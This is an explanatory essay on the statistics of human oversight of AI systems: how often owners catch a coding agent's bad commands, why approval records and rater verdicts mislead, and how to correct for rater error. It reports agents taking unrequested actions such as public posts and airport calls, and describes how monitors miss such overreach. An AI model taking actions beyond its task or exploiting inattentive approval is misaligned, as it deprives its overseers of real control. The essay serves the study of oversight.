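All these ratios treat the catch rate as a single number, but it depends on the kind of mistake. Dong and colleagues' experts caught 29% of planted scores that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. Among Yan's participants, 79% blocked a public post announcing that the user was travelling, but only 12% blocked an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. (Many of them may have wanted the call. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task hadn't asked for it, whether or not the participant would have minded.)

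People also miss a larger share of bad cases when bad cases are rare. Psychologists have studied this *low-prevalence effect* mainly by asking people to search pictures for a target. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most a tenth of the pictures. In studies of rare targets, miss rates have reached 30% among radiologists and 95% among baggage screeners. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs, but only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised the catch rate, and these also raised false alarms. In Yan's study, seven of the 18 actions were bad, a far higher share than most owners of a working agent would see, so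 the catch rate of 59.6% may overstate what people would catch in ordinary use.

If the effect carries over to permission prompts, the owner will catch a smaller share of bad commands as the agent improves. Suppose the share of bad commands falls from 5% to 1%, and the owner's catch rate falls with it from 60% to 30%. Per thousand commands, the number of bad ones drops from 50 to 10, but the number the owner catches drops from 30 to 3. The log then shows a tenfold drop in errors when the actual drop is fivefold.

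A visible failure may make supervisors more attentive, though perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an agent whose work sometimes contained a defect with no outward sign. They resolved 12 of 24 such defects when the agent had visibly failed on the task just before, but only 1 of 11 when it had completed one task correctly in between. The numbers are small, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive. Participants often remained highly confident after missing a defect, so an owner's growing confidence is a poor substitute for a measured catch rate. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving.

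Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough to make people read them. Another 35 of Yan's participants first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for actions such as spending money or deleting things. They received about 11 prompts on average instead of 18, yet they approved 67% of the overreaching actions that reached them, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action. The two rates aren't fully comparable because the participants' own rules determined which prompts they saw. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to tire anyone.

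Some prompts also give even an attentive person little information about what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains.

### A thousand approvals without a rejection

Each approval's ratio of 1.12 applies only to the command approved. The thousand approvals concern a thousand different commands, so the owner can't multiply their ratios together to reach near-certainty. Multiplying is correct when several people judge the same command independently. About twenty such approvals would multiply the odds that the command is safe by ten.

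To learn about the agent's error rate $p$, the owner can ask how large it could be without making such a clean record surprising. Assume for now that the owner catches every bad command and that the commands are independent. The probability of seeing no rejections in $n$ commands is then at most $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

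*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact formula that the *rule of three* approximates, for medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. For a thousand approvals and no rejections, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the error rate. If more than three commands in a thousand were bad, a perfect rater would have had less than a 5% chance of rejecting none.

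Medical reviewers know that this depends on how hard anyone looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the methods of detection were before reading anything into a count of zero. A rater with catch rate $c$ rejects a given command as bad with probability $pc$, so the bound becomes

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n \times c}$$

At a catch rate of 13.6%, a thousand approvals are consistent with an error rate as high as 2.2%, or 22 bad commands. They provide about as much evidence as 136 approvals from someone who catches every error. The owner would need about 7,350 approvals without a rejection to bring the bound back down to 0.3%. At the 5% catch rate of the long sessions, the bound for a thousand approvals is 6%.

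The bound also depends on the kind of mistake. If the owner caught each kind as often as Yan's participants did, a thousand approvals would put an upper bound of about 0.4% of actions on unrequested public posts and about 2.5% on unrequested phone calls. If the owner never notices a kind of mistake, $c$ is zero and no number of approvals bounds its rate.

An unbroken run of approvals is also evidence about the person who gave them. Ordinary users of Claude Code refuse about 3% of prompts. If the owner refused each prompt independently with that probability, the chance of a thousand approvals in a row would be $0.97^{1000}$, which is less than one in a trillion. This owner must therefore differ from the average user. Perhaps the agent is unusually good and the owner understands its commands well enough never to refuse a harmless one, or perhaps the owner stopped reading some time ago. If the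 owner did stop reading, the relevant catch rate is lower than 13.6%, and the bound of 2.2% is too optimistic.

### Correcting an approval rate

When raters have rejected some outputs, an observer can try to work back from the approval rate to the true success rate. Approved outputs are a mixture of good ones that raters approved correctly and bad ones that they approved by mistake. If $s$ is the true success rate, $a$ the approval rate, $f$ the false-rejection rate and $m$ the false-approval rate, then

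$$a = s(1-f) + (1-s)m$$

Solving for $s$ gives

$$s = \frac{a - m}{1 - f - m}$$

Epidemiologists call this the *Rogan-Gladen estimator*, after Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper, and use it to estimate how many people have a disease when the test for it is sometimes wrong.

Suppose that raters approve 75% of a system's answers and reject 10% of good ones. If they also approve 40% of bad answers, the true success rate is (0.75 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.10 − 0.40), or 70%. If they approve 60% of bad answers, it is (0.75 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.10 − 0.60), or 50%. A system with a 75% approval rate could therefore be failing 30% of the time or 50% of the time. Training on approval can increase the share of bad answers that raters approve, so if a developer measured that share on an earlier version of the system, the figure may be too low for the current one.

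The denominator equals the catch rate minus the false-rejection rate. If the two rates are equal, raters reject bad outputs as often as good ones, so the approval rate would be the same however many outputs were good. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that the formula then divides by zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the corrected estimate becomes unstable even when the denominator is only small, because dividing by a small number magnifies every error in the approval rate.

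The figures from Claude Code are an extreme case. With a catch rate of 13.6% and a false-rejection rate of 3%, the denominator is only 0.106. An approval rate of 97% then implies that 100% of the commands are safe, 96% implies 91%, and 98% implies an impossible 109%. The 100% is circular, because the 3% false-rejection rate came from assuming that nearly every prompt was for a safe command. If users never refused a safe command, the 3% of requests they refuse would all be bad and would make up 13.6% of the bad requests, so 22% of the agent's requests would be bad. Nobody has suggested that the true figure is close to 22%, and Anthropic thinks most of the commands are probably safe, but the reasons for thinking so have to come from something other than the approval rate.

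Developers can estimate the error rates from a *calibration set*, a collection of outputs with known ground truth. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this for AI judges, and the same calculation works for people, with either one pair of error rates for everybody or a separate pair for each rater. In *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) criticise the standard correction for treating estimated error rates as if they were known exactly. In the example above, suppose the 40% false-approval rate came from raters approving 20 of 50 planted bad answers. Its 95% interval then runs from about 26% to 54%, so the corrected success rate could be anything from 76% down to 59%, before allowing for uncertainty in the other figures.

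The error rates measured on the calibration set must also hold for the cases being estimated. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 pairs of reviewers' comments to measure how well an AI model recognised when two comments made a similar point, then corrected the model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. The researchers acknowledge that this assumes the error rates were the same in both sets. The assumption is riskier for human raters who tire or who miss more when mistakes are rare. If half the outputs in a calibration set are bad, raters could catch a larger share of them than they would in ordinary use.

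The Rogan-Gladen correction doesn't help when a reviewer has approved everything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations in which an automated reviewer flagged nothing, so the formula gave an estimate of zero defects, but human reviewers confirmed 23. The coding agent's owner has also rejected nothing, so the formula gives a success rate of 100% or more, and the adjusted rule of three works better.

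### How many comparisons are enough

Comparisons need a different calculation, because a single one says only which of two outputs a rater preferred. Suppose that developers want to know whether raters really prefer a new model to an old one. Lee defines the *margin* $\delta$ as the distance between the new model's true win rate and 50%, leaving out ties. The number of independent judgements needed to detect it is approximately

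$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 1.28)^2}{4\delta^2} \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of announcing a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting one that does. A model that wins 56% of comparisons has a margin of 0.06, so developers need 2.63/0.0036, or about 731 judgements. Halving the margin quadruples the number needed. At a win rate of 53% they need about 2,900, and at 51% about 26,000.

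Evaluators often have fewer judgements than this. Lee examined 34 pairs of models, each with at least 200 decisive judgements on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots. Six of the pairs had margins of 10 percentage points or less, and the median margin among those six required about 500 judgements. Lee suggests first collecting between 30 and 100 judgements to estimate the margin roughly and see whether the full study is affordable.

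Two models may differ even when a test finds no significant difference between them. If the new model's true win rate is 56% and developers collect 200 judgements, they have only about a 40% chance of detecting the difference. If it wins exactly 112 of the 200, the 95% interval for its win rate runs from about 49% to 63%, which includes both a tie and a substantial advantage. To support a claim of equality, developers should decide in advance how small a difference they would ignore, then collect enough judgements for the whole interval to fit inside that range. If they would ignore anything between 48% and 52%, they need at least 2,400 judgements, even if the raters split exactly evenly.

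The same caution applies when a company compares approval rates before and after a change to its agent. If users approve 97% of requests in both periods, a small sample could miss a real change in what they approve. Even a large sample might not reveal a change in how carefully they read the requests.

### Repeated verdicts and shared mistakes

These sample sizes assume independent judgements. One rater's verdicts tend to resemble each other, because the same person brings the same tastes and the same gaps in knowledge to every case. Statisticians express the loss as a *design effect*, the factor by which dependence increases the variance of an average. If verdicts come in groups of $k$ and $\rho$ is the correlation between two verdicts in the same group, then

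$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (k-1)\rho \qquad\qquad \text{effective number} = \frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Suppose ten raters give 100 verdicts each, and the correlation $\rho$ between verdicts from the same rater is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95, so the thousand verdicts carry about as much information as 168 independent ones. If one rater gives all thousand, the design effect is about 51 and the effective number is about 20. Asking that rater for another thousand verdicts barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed $1/\rho$, which is 20 here. A thousand raters who each give one verdict would avoid this loss.

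Even very small correlations between judgements matter when the margin is small. Lee calculates that detecting a margin of 0.05 takes 1,051 independent judgements. If all the judgements belong to one group with a correlation of 0.0001, the number rises to 1,174. With a correlation of 0.001, no number is enough, because the effective number of independent judgements can't exceed 1,000. In the Chatbot Arena data, Lee found that correlation between judgements on the same request barely reduced the effective number, and concluded that small margins were the real obstacle there. That check did not cover repeated judgements by the same person, which a company gets when it sends thousands of items to a small team.

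Dependence between the cases similarly weakens the owner's record. Suppose the thousand commands came from 25 afternoons of 40 commands each, with a correlation of 0.2 between any two commands from the same afternoon in whether they are bad. The design effect is 8.8, so the commands count for about 114 independent cases. As a rough estimate, the rule of three then gives an upper bound of 2.6% for an owner who catches everything and about 19% for one who catches 13.6%. The correlation of 0.2 is only an illustration, but a log that records when each command ran would let the owner see how repetitive the work was.

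Adding raters helps most when they miss different errors. Suppose a command runs only if five people approve it, and each misses 40% of bad commands. If their misses are independent, all five miss only $0.4^5$, or about 1%, of bad commands. If they all miss the same ones, the group misses 40%, the same as one person. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), which studied people looking for rare cancerous cells in images of blood, warns that raters who see few bad cases can develop the same bias towards answering "no", so their errors become correlated and averaging doesn't remove them. Requiring five approvals also blocks more safe commands. If each person independently rejects 3% of them, the group blocks about 14%.

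## Why raters contradict themselves and one another

Suppose the coding agent proposes the same command on Monday and on Thursday, in the same circumstances, and the owner allows it the first time and refuses it the second. If the question was whether the command was safe, one of the two verdicts was wrong. A catch rate counts such mistakes without explaining them. The explanation matters because some contradictions are evidence about the agent's work, while others only reveal something about the person judging it. Five causes are worth separating:

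| Cause | Example | Would the same rater repeat the verdict? | What the verdict can show about the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention | The owner clicks "allow" without reading | Often, out of habit | Almost nothing |
| No opinion | Somebody has to score a one-word greeting out of 100 | Only by chance | Nothing |
| A preference formed on the spot | A neutral answer seems balanced one day and evasive the next | If the same considerations come to mind | Something, but less than a settled view would |
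| A different reading of the criterion | One rater takes "helpful" to mean informative, another takes it to mean kind | Yes | Whether the output had the quality this rater had in mind |
| A real difference of values or expertise | Two doctors accept different risks, or only one of them knows about a drug interaction | Yes | For values, whether this rater finds the output acceptable; for expertise, whether it is correct |

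*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats lapses of attention and unclear guidelines as noise that researchers should try to remove, and disagreement rooted in personal beliefs as signal they should keep. Assessing competence requires a different division. If the claim is that a system gets its facts right, a disagreement about values is irrelevant, but a disagreement between a specialist and a layperson may be the only sign of an error in the output. Inattention matters indirectly, because inattentive raters catch fewer errors, which makes every approval weaker evidence of competence.

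Disagreement is also a poor measure of inattention. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how raters read as they compared pairs of answers, and those who read less of an answer did not disagree more. Two people who skim may both pick the answer with the more confident opening. Raters also reread the answer they chose more than the one they rejected, so they may have been confirming their choice rather than looking for faults in the other answer.

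### The same rater, three days later

*Test-retest agreement* is how often a rater gives the same verdict when judging the same item again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of it. Participants compared two chatbot answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. The chatbot had personal details about them when it wrote one answer but not the other. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases (68%). They repeated their choice in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called an answer "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better".

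A simple model helps to interpret these figures. If a rater has a favourite in each pair and picks it with probability $p$ on each occasion, the chance of making the same choice twice is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

This equals 68% when $p$ is 0.8. A rater who picks their favourite four times out of five will therefore contradict themselves on almost a third of pairs. The same calculation gives a $p$ of about 0.85 for the strong preferences and 0.71 for the slight ones.

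With only ten people, the gap between strong and slight preferences could easily be chance. Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a change, so some of the 24 changes may not have been reversals. These were also matters of taste, and raters may be more consistent on questions of fact, such as whether a command deletes a file. If they changed 32% of their verdicts on a yes-or-no question of fact, at least 16% of their verdicts across both rounds would be wrong.

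### Ratings with no opinion behind them

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political question months apart, their answers were often almost unrelated. Many seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. Survey researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. Psychologists have described a milder problem, *constructed preferences*, in which people form a preference when asked for one, using whatever comes to mind. They may choose option A over option B but give B the higher rating, or react differently to "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate".

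Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for both problems in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. PRISM is the set of chatbot ratings out of 100 that Chen and colleagues analysed. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various requests, also out of 100. The researchers used software to find pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 20% of pairs in PRISM (136 of 683) and 36% in PluriHarms (240 of 673) were inconsistent. The rate depends heavily on which pairs the researchers count. For example, it was 55% in a wider pool of about 44,000 PRISM pairs.

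Only 44 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had exactly the same message, answer and model. Ghafouri and colleagues read these and attributed 25 to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences, four to confusion or careless reading, and one to a real but unsettled view. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive. These explanations are the researchers' guesses, and others are possible. PRISM participants rated several models' answers together, so the same greeting may have scored lower beside a warmer one.

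PluriHarms includes three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, but no exact repeats. The same person's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

To find out whether inconsistent raters change the overall verdict, Ghafouri and colleagues also measured consistency by comparing how much each rater's scores varied within a topic, such as privacy or self-harm, with how much they varied across random sets of that rater's scores. They counted the half of the raters who varied less within topics as more consistent. They then repeatedly drew five raters for each request and classified the request as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Removing the less consistent half of the raters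 changed the classification of 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half also rated harm 13.2 points higher on average.

The paper's appendix counts 17 changed classifications but does not show how the 18.6% follows from them. Keeping only the *less* consistent half of the raters changed 11, so much of the effect may come from using a different panel. The consistency measure is also questionable, because requests on one topic can differ in how harmful they are. A rater who distinguishes a mild request from a severe one will look less consistent than a rater who scores both at 90. The experiment shows that a five-person majority can depend on who is on the panel, but not that the stricter raters were right.

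### Are changeable answers still usable?

A defender of RLHF can accept all this and still use the data. Someone who picks answer A over answer B in 75% of contexts weakly prefers A, and a reward model can learn that weak preference. Economists and psychologists call this a *random utility* view, and the Bradley-Terry model is one version of it.

Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences, when a rater weighs legitimate considerations differently on different occasions. But they argue that it doesn't distinguish these from two other cases. In one, the rater has no preference, so the variation can't reveal one. In the other, the rater's judgments depend on something the model should not learn, such as the wording of a request or the order of the answers.

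The second case is more serious for comparisons. Collecting more verdicts offsets random guesses, but if undecided raters tend to pick whichever answer appears first, more verdicts will only make a developer surer of a false result. Shuffling the answers solves that problem. An effect of wording, like the one in the reactor example, is harder to remove because nobody can randomize over every possible wording of a request.

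Ghafouri and colleagues think simple inattention does not explain their findings, because the inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks and varied with the wording and type of content. But an attention check catches people who have stopped reading altogether and may miss those who read only enough to pass.

### Reasons for choices that people had not made

In a 2005 experiment, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, secretly swapped the pictures and asked them to explain their choice. The participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether it also affects people who rate AI answers.

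Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. For four of the pairs, researchers swapped the answers after the participant chose, presented the rejected one as the participant's choice and asked why it was better. Participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, the participant called its information "specific and accurate".

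Participants who missed a swap did not always invent a reason. In 21% of the 200 cases, the participant's explanation drew on the swapped answer. In 34.5% it fitted the answer they had originally chosen, which suggests that they remembered something about it, and in 35.5% it was too vague to match to either. AI models sorted the explanations, with some human checking, so these percentages are approximate.

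The page also made the swap hard to notice by showing one answer with no label and nothing to compare it with. Wu acknowledges that professional raters often see both answers throughout. The software had already recorded the participants' real choices. The experiment shows that people may not notice when someone changes the record of what they chose, but it doesn't show that they would choose differently if asked again, which is what a test-retest study measures.

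The finding also weakens a safeguard that a developer might use, which is to ask raters to explain their choices to make sure they are thinking. When participants missed a swap, their explanations were similar in length, and in the time they took, to their explanations of choices they had really made. Even if the coding agent's owner writes a sensible reason beside each approval, they may have thought of it only after clicking.

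### How unreliable verdicts affect a reward model

Wu also tested how many wrong labels it takes to damage a reward model. Wu reversed the labels on a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 comparisons in the dataset used in Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), then trained two small reward models on the results, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters.

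Developers usually check a reward model by its *pairwise accuracy*, the share of test pairs in which it scores the answer raters chose higher than the other. Wu also measured the *reward margin*, the average amount by which the chosen answer outscores the other. The smaller model's margin fell by half when about 16% of labels were wrong, and the larger model's fell by half at about 33%. Yet the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

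The Bradley-Terry model explains the difference. Let $p$ be the probability that a rater prefers answer A. If somebody reverses a random share $s$ of the labels, the probability that a label favours A becomes

$$p' = (1-s)\,p + s\,(1-p)$$

Suppose 80% of raters prefer A, and 20% of the labels are then reversed at random. The share of labels favouring A falls to 68%, and the gap between the two scores falls from $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39, to $\ln(0.68/0.32)$, or 0.75, but A still scores higher. Random errors shrink the gap without changing the order until half the labels are wrong, so they have little effect on pairwise accuracy.

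A smaller gap can still matter when developers use the scores. Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, let the reward models pick the best ones, and graded the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. The benefit of picking shrank as the number of wrong labels grew, and inevitably disappeared when half were wrong, since such labels carry no information. Even then, the reward model's scores for its picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. A developer who watched only those scores would have thought that selection was working.

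Errors on close pairs did the most harm. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the smallest margins, the smaller reward model ranked 40% of test pairs differently from its original version. Reversing the 30% with the largest margins changed the ranking of 23%. Raters' real errors probably cluster among close pairs, if slight preferences are as unstable as they appeared in the three-day test. But Wu reversed every label in the close group, whereas undecided raters would get about half of them right. The experiment therefore better represents raters who share a bias that decides close cases, such as a liking for longer answers.

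Some developers leave out weak preferences. Anthropic did so in its 2022 dataset, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its model only on strong preferences. This removes many unreliable labels, but it also removes evidence about how raters choose between two answers of similar quality.

### How often raters agree with one another

Several early studies of language models reported agreement between raters who compared two outputs. They include OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) and its InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) also reported such agreement, and compared people's verdicts on chatbots with those of an AI judge.

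Newer studies have used experts. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI had professionals compare pieces of work from their own occupation, and each comparison took over an hour on average. *AgenticFinBench* (2026) used senior financial experts, and *Ideation Arena* (2026) had a panel of experts judge research ideas written by AI. In *MKA* (2026), experts passed or failed professional work on a list of specific criteria instead of comparing outputs.

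| Study | Who judged what | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Paid raters, summaries | 73% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Paid raters, answers to instructions | 73% among raters who supplied training data, 77% among others |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Anthropic's researchers against crowdworkers, chatbot answers | 63% |
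| *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* | People, chatbot answers | 81% without ties, 63% with ties |
| *GDPval* | Professionals, work from their occupation | 71% |
| *AgenticFinBench* | Senior financial experts, financial work | 71% with ties |
| *Ideation Arena* | Experts, research ideas | 57%, counting ties as half votes |
| *MKA* | Experts, pass or fail on factual checks | 99.8% |

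The percentages aren't directly comparable. Allowing ties gives raters a third option, which lowered agreement from 81% to 63% in one study. Agreement also depends on how similar the outputs are. OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest pairs of summaries and 80% of the easiest. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that experts likewise agreed much more when comparing a strong, a middling and a weak system than when several of the systems were close in quality. Agreement may therefore fall as competing models become closer in quality, even if raters are as careful as before.

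Agreement between raters is also not a direct measure of their accuracy. If one answer in each pair is better and two raters each pick it 84% of the time, independently, they will agree on about 73% of pairs. They will also agree on about 73% if they always agree on 46% of the pairs and each toss a coin for the rest. Every verdict is fairly good evidence in the first case, but more than half are worthless in the second. Developers would need repeated verdicts on the same pairs to tell the two cases apart.

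Rankings of systems can be stable even when individual verdicts are not. In *Ideation Arena*, removing a random half of the raters barely changed the order, though a ranking based on a bias the raters share would be just as stable.

### One rubric, several standards

The near-perfect agreement in *MKA* came from criteria that left little to interpret, such as whether a computed value was within a stated tolerance. Experts who apply vaguer criteria can disagree badly, even after training. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to score 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health. After practising with a detailed rubric for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and potential harm. Real differences between the answers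 accounted for only about 27% of the variation in the scores. The rest came from differences between raters and from measurement error.

Disagreement was among the highest for answers about suicide and self-harm, and lowest for answers about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Low agreement figures can arise partly because the answers were similar in quality, which leaves few real differences to detect. But the psychiatrists' disagreements were too regular to be just noise. On "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", one psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers. Another gave a 4 to 170 of the 360, including 163 that the first had given a 2.

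Interviews showed that the stricter psychiatrist gave high marks only if the answer reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues call this a genuine disagreement about what AI should do in mental health. The criterion also looks ambiguous. If the rubric had asked whether the answer stated that it came from an AI, both psychiatrists could have agreed on whether it did, while still disagreeing about whether it should. Their average score of about 3 doesn't show whether the answer included that statement or whether it should have.

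Repeating the test would not have revealed the problem, because both psychiatrists applied their standards consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues make the same point about the word "helpful" and recommend interviewing raters or comparing how different groups respond to the same items. Written definitions help only if raters follow them. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes raters deciding whether conversations fitted a definition of non-violent crime. Some put a conversation under "financial harm" instead, even though it could belong to more than one category.

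Many disagreements in ordinary preference data have little to do with correctness. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Raters preferred different answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. They read samples of these disputed pairs and listed the likely causes, often more than one for each. Length was a factor in 38% of the sampled MultiPref disputes and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, and an ambiguous request was a factor in about a fifth of each. Factual errors and other clear failures were a factor in only 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample.

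So most of these disputes would not be evidence against a system's factual competence. But Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes from the answers without interviewing the raters, and they may have missed some errors. A rater who rejected a long answer because of a mistake in its last paragraph could seem to prefer short answers.

Differences in expertise can divide raters even more than differences in taste. *Rating Roulette* (2025) examined ratings of summaries on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Experts agreed with one another at 0.80 on whether a summary was consistent with its source, and at 0.40 on whether it was relevant. Agreement between experts and crowdworkers never exceeded 0.25 on any quality. If a developer pooled verdicts from a group made up mostly of crowdworkers, they could easily outvote an expert who had spotted a factual error.

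## Measuring and correcting rater error

When raters disagree, a developer needs a way to decide whose verdicts to trust, usually without knowing the correct answers. A common first step is to measure how often raters agree, correcting for the agreement expected by chance.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two people each approve 90% of a coding agent's commands. If both approved at random, they would both approve 81% of the commands (0.9 × 0.9) and both reject 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree on 82% without reading anything. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

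$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the raters agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If the two raters agree on 85% of commands and chance agreement is 82%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. If each approved only half the commands, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 85% would give a kappa of 0.70.

Kappa also depends on how common bad outputs are. Two raters who each judge 95% of good commands and 95% of bad ones correctly, and who err independently, agree on 90.5% of commands regardless of how many are bad. Their kappa is 0.81 when half the commands are bad, but 0.14 when only 1% are. A low kappa on a log of mostly good commands is therefore weak evidence that the raters were careless.

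Kappa compares two raters who judged the same items. Many companies instead have hundreds of raters who each judge a few. *Krippendorff's alpha* handles any number of raters and tolerates missing verdicts:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Krippendorff's alpha is $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the disagreement between verdicts on the same item and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if verdicts were unrelated to the items. On a rating scale, alpha can count a 1 against a 5 as a larger disagreement than a 4 against a 5. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reports alpha for 20 datasets. It was 0.88 for naming the object in a small picture, 0.28 for the chatbot comparisons in MultiPref, and 0.01 for preferences between synthetic voices.

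### Estimating each rater's errors

Neither statistic shows which rater is wrong. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a way to estimate individual error rates for the entries in patient records when the true answers are unknown. The method gives each rater a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often that rater gives each verdict for each true answer. For approvals and rejections, the matrix contains the rater's catch rate, false-rejection rate and their complements.

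The algorithm starts by guessing the true labels, usually by majority vote. It treats the guesses as correct and counts each rater's apparent errors. It then uses these error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible label:

$$P(T_i = t \mid \text{verdicts}) = \frac{\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'} \pi_{t'} \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',\,y_{ij}}}$$

$T_i$ is the true label of item $i$, $\pi_t$ is the share of items whose true label is $t$, and $C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}$ is the probability that rater $j$ gives the verdict $y_{ij}$ when the true label is $t$. The algorithm then re-estimates the confusion matrices, counting an item that is 70% likely to be bad as 0.7 of a bad item and 0.3 of a good one. It repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

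Suppose three raters judge commands independently, half the commands are bad, and the raters are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. The majority is right if the best rater and at least one other are right, or if the best rater is wrong and both others are right:

$$0.9 \times (1 - 0.4^2) + 0.1 \times 0.6^2 = 0.792$$

Majority vote is thus right 79.2% of the time, worse than the best rater alone. The optimal rule weights each verdict by the log-odds that the rater is right, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The best rater's weight is 2.20 and the other two raters' are 0.41 each, so the weighted verdict always matches the best rater's and is right 90% of the time. The weaker raters still affect how confident the developer should be. The best rater's verdict is 95% likely to be right when both agree with it and 80% likely when both disagree.

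The algorithm can find the best rater because accurate raters agree with others more often. Here the best rater agrees with each of the other two on 58% of commands, while the other two agree with each other on only 52%. With a large sample, the algorithm's first estimates of the three raters' accuracies would be 82%, 76% and 76%, because it compares each rater with a majority that includes that rater. The second round gives 78%, 70% and 70%. After many more rounds, the estimates reach 90%, 60% and 60%, which fits Dawid and Skene's description of the algorithm as "slow but sure".

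Small samples can make these accuracy estimates unreliable. If the raters' errors are equally common on good and bad commands, we can calculate their accuracies from how often each pair agrees. With a thousand commands, the 52% agreement rate could easily come out as 54% by chance, which would put the best rater's estimated accuracy at 78%. At 51%, the same calculation would give an impossible 107%.

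The agreement rates would also be the same if every true label were reversed and the raters were right only 10%, 40% and 40% of the time. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) therefore requires the developer to assume that at least one named rater is informative. Starting from a majority vote requires a similar assumption about the group.

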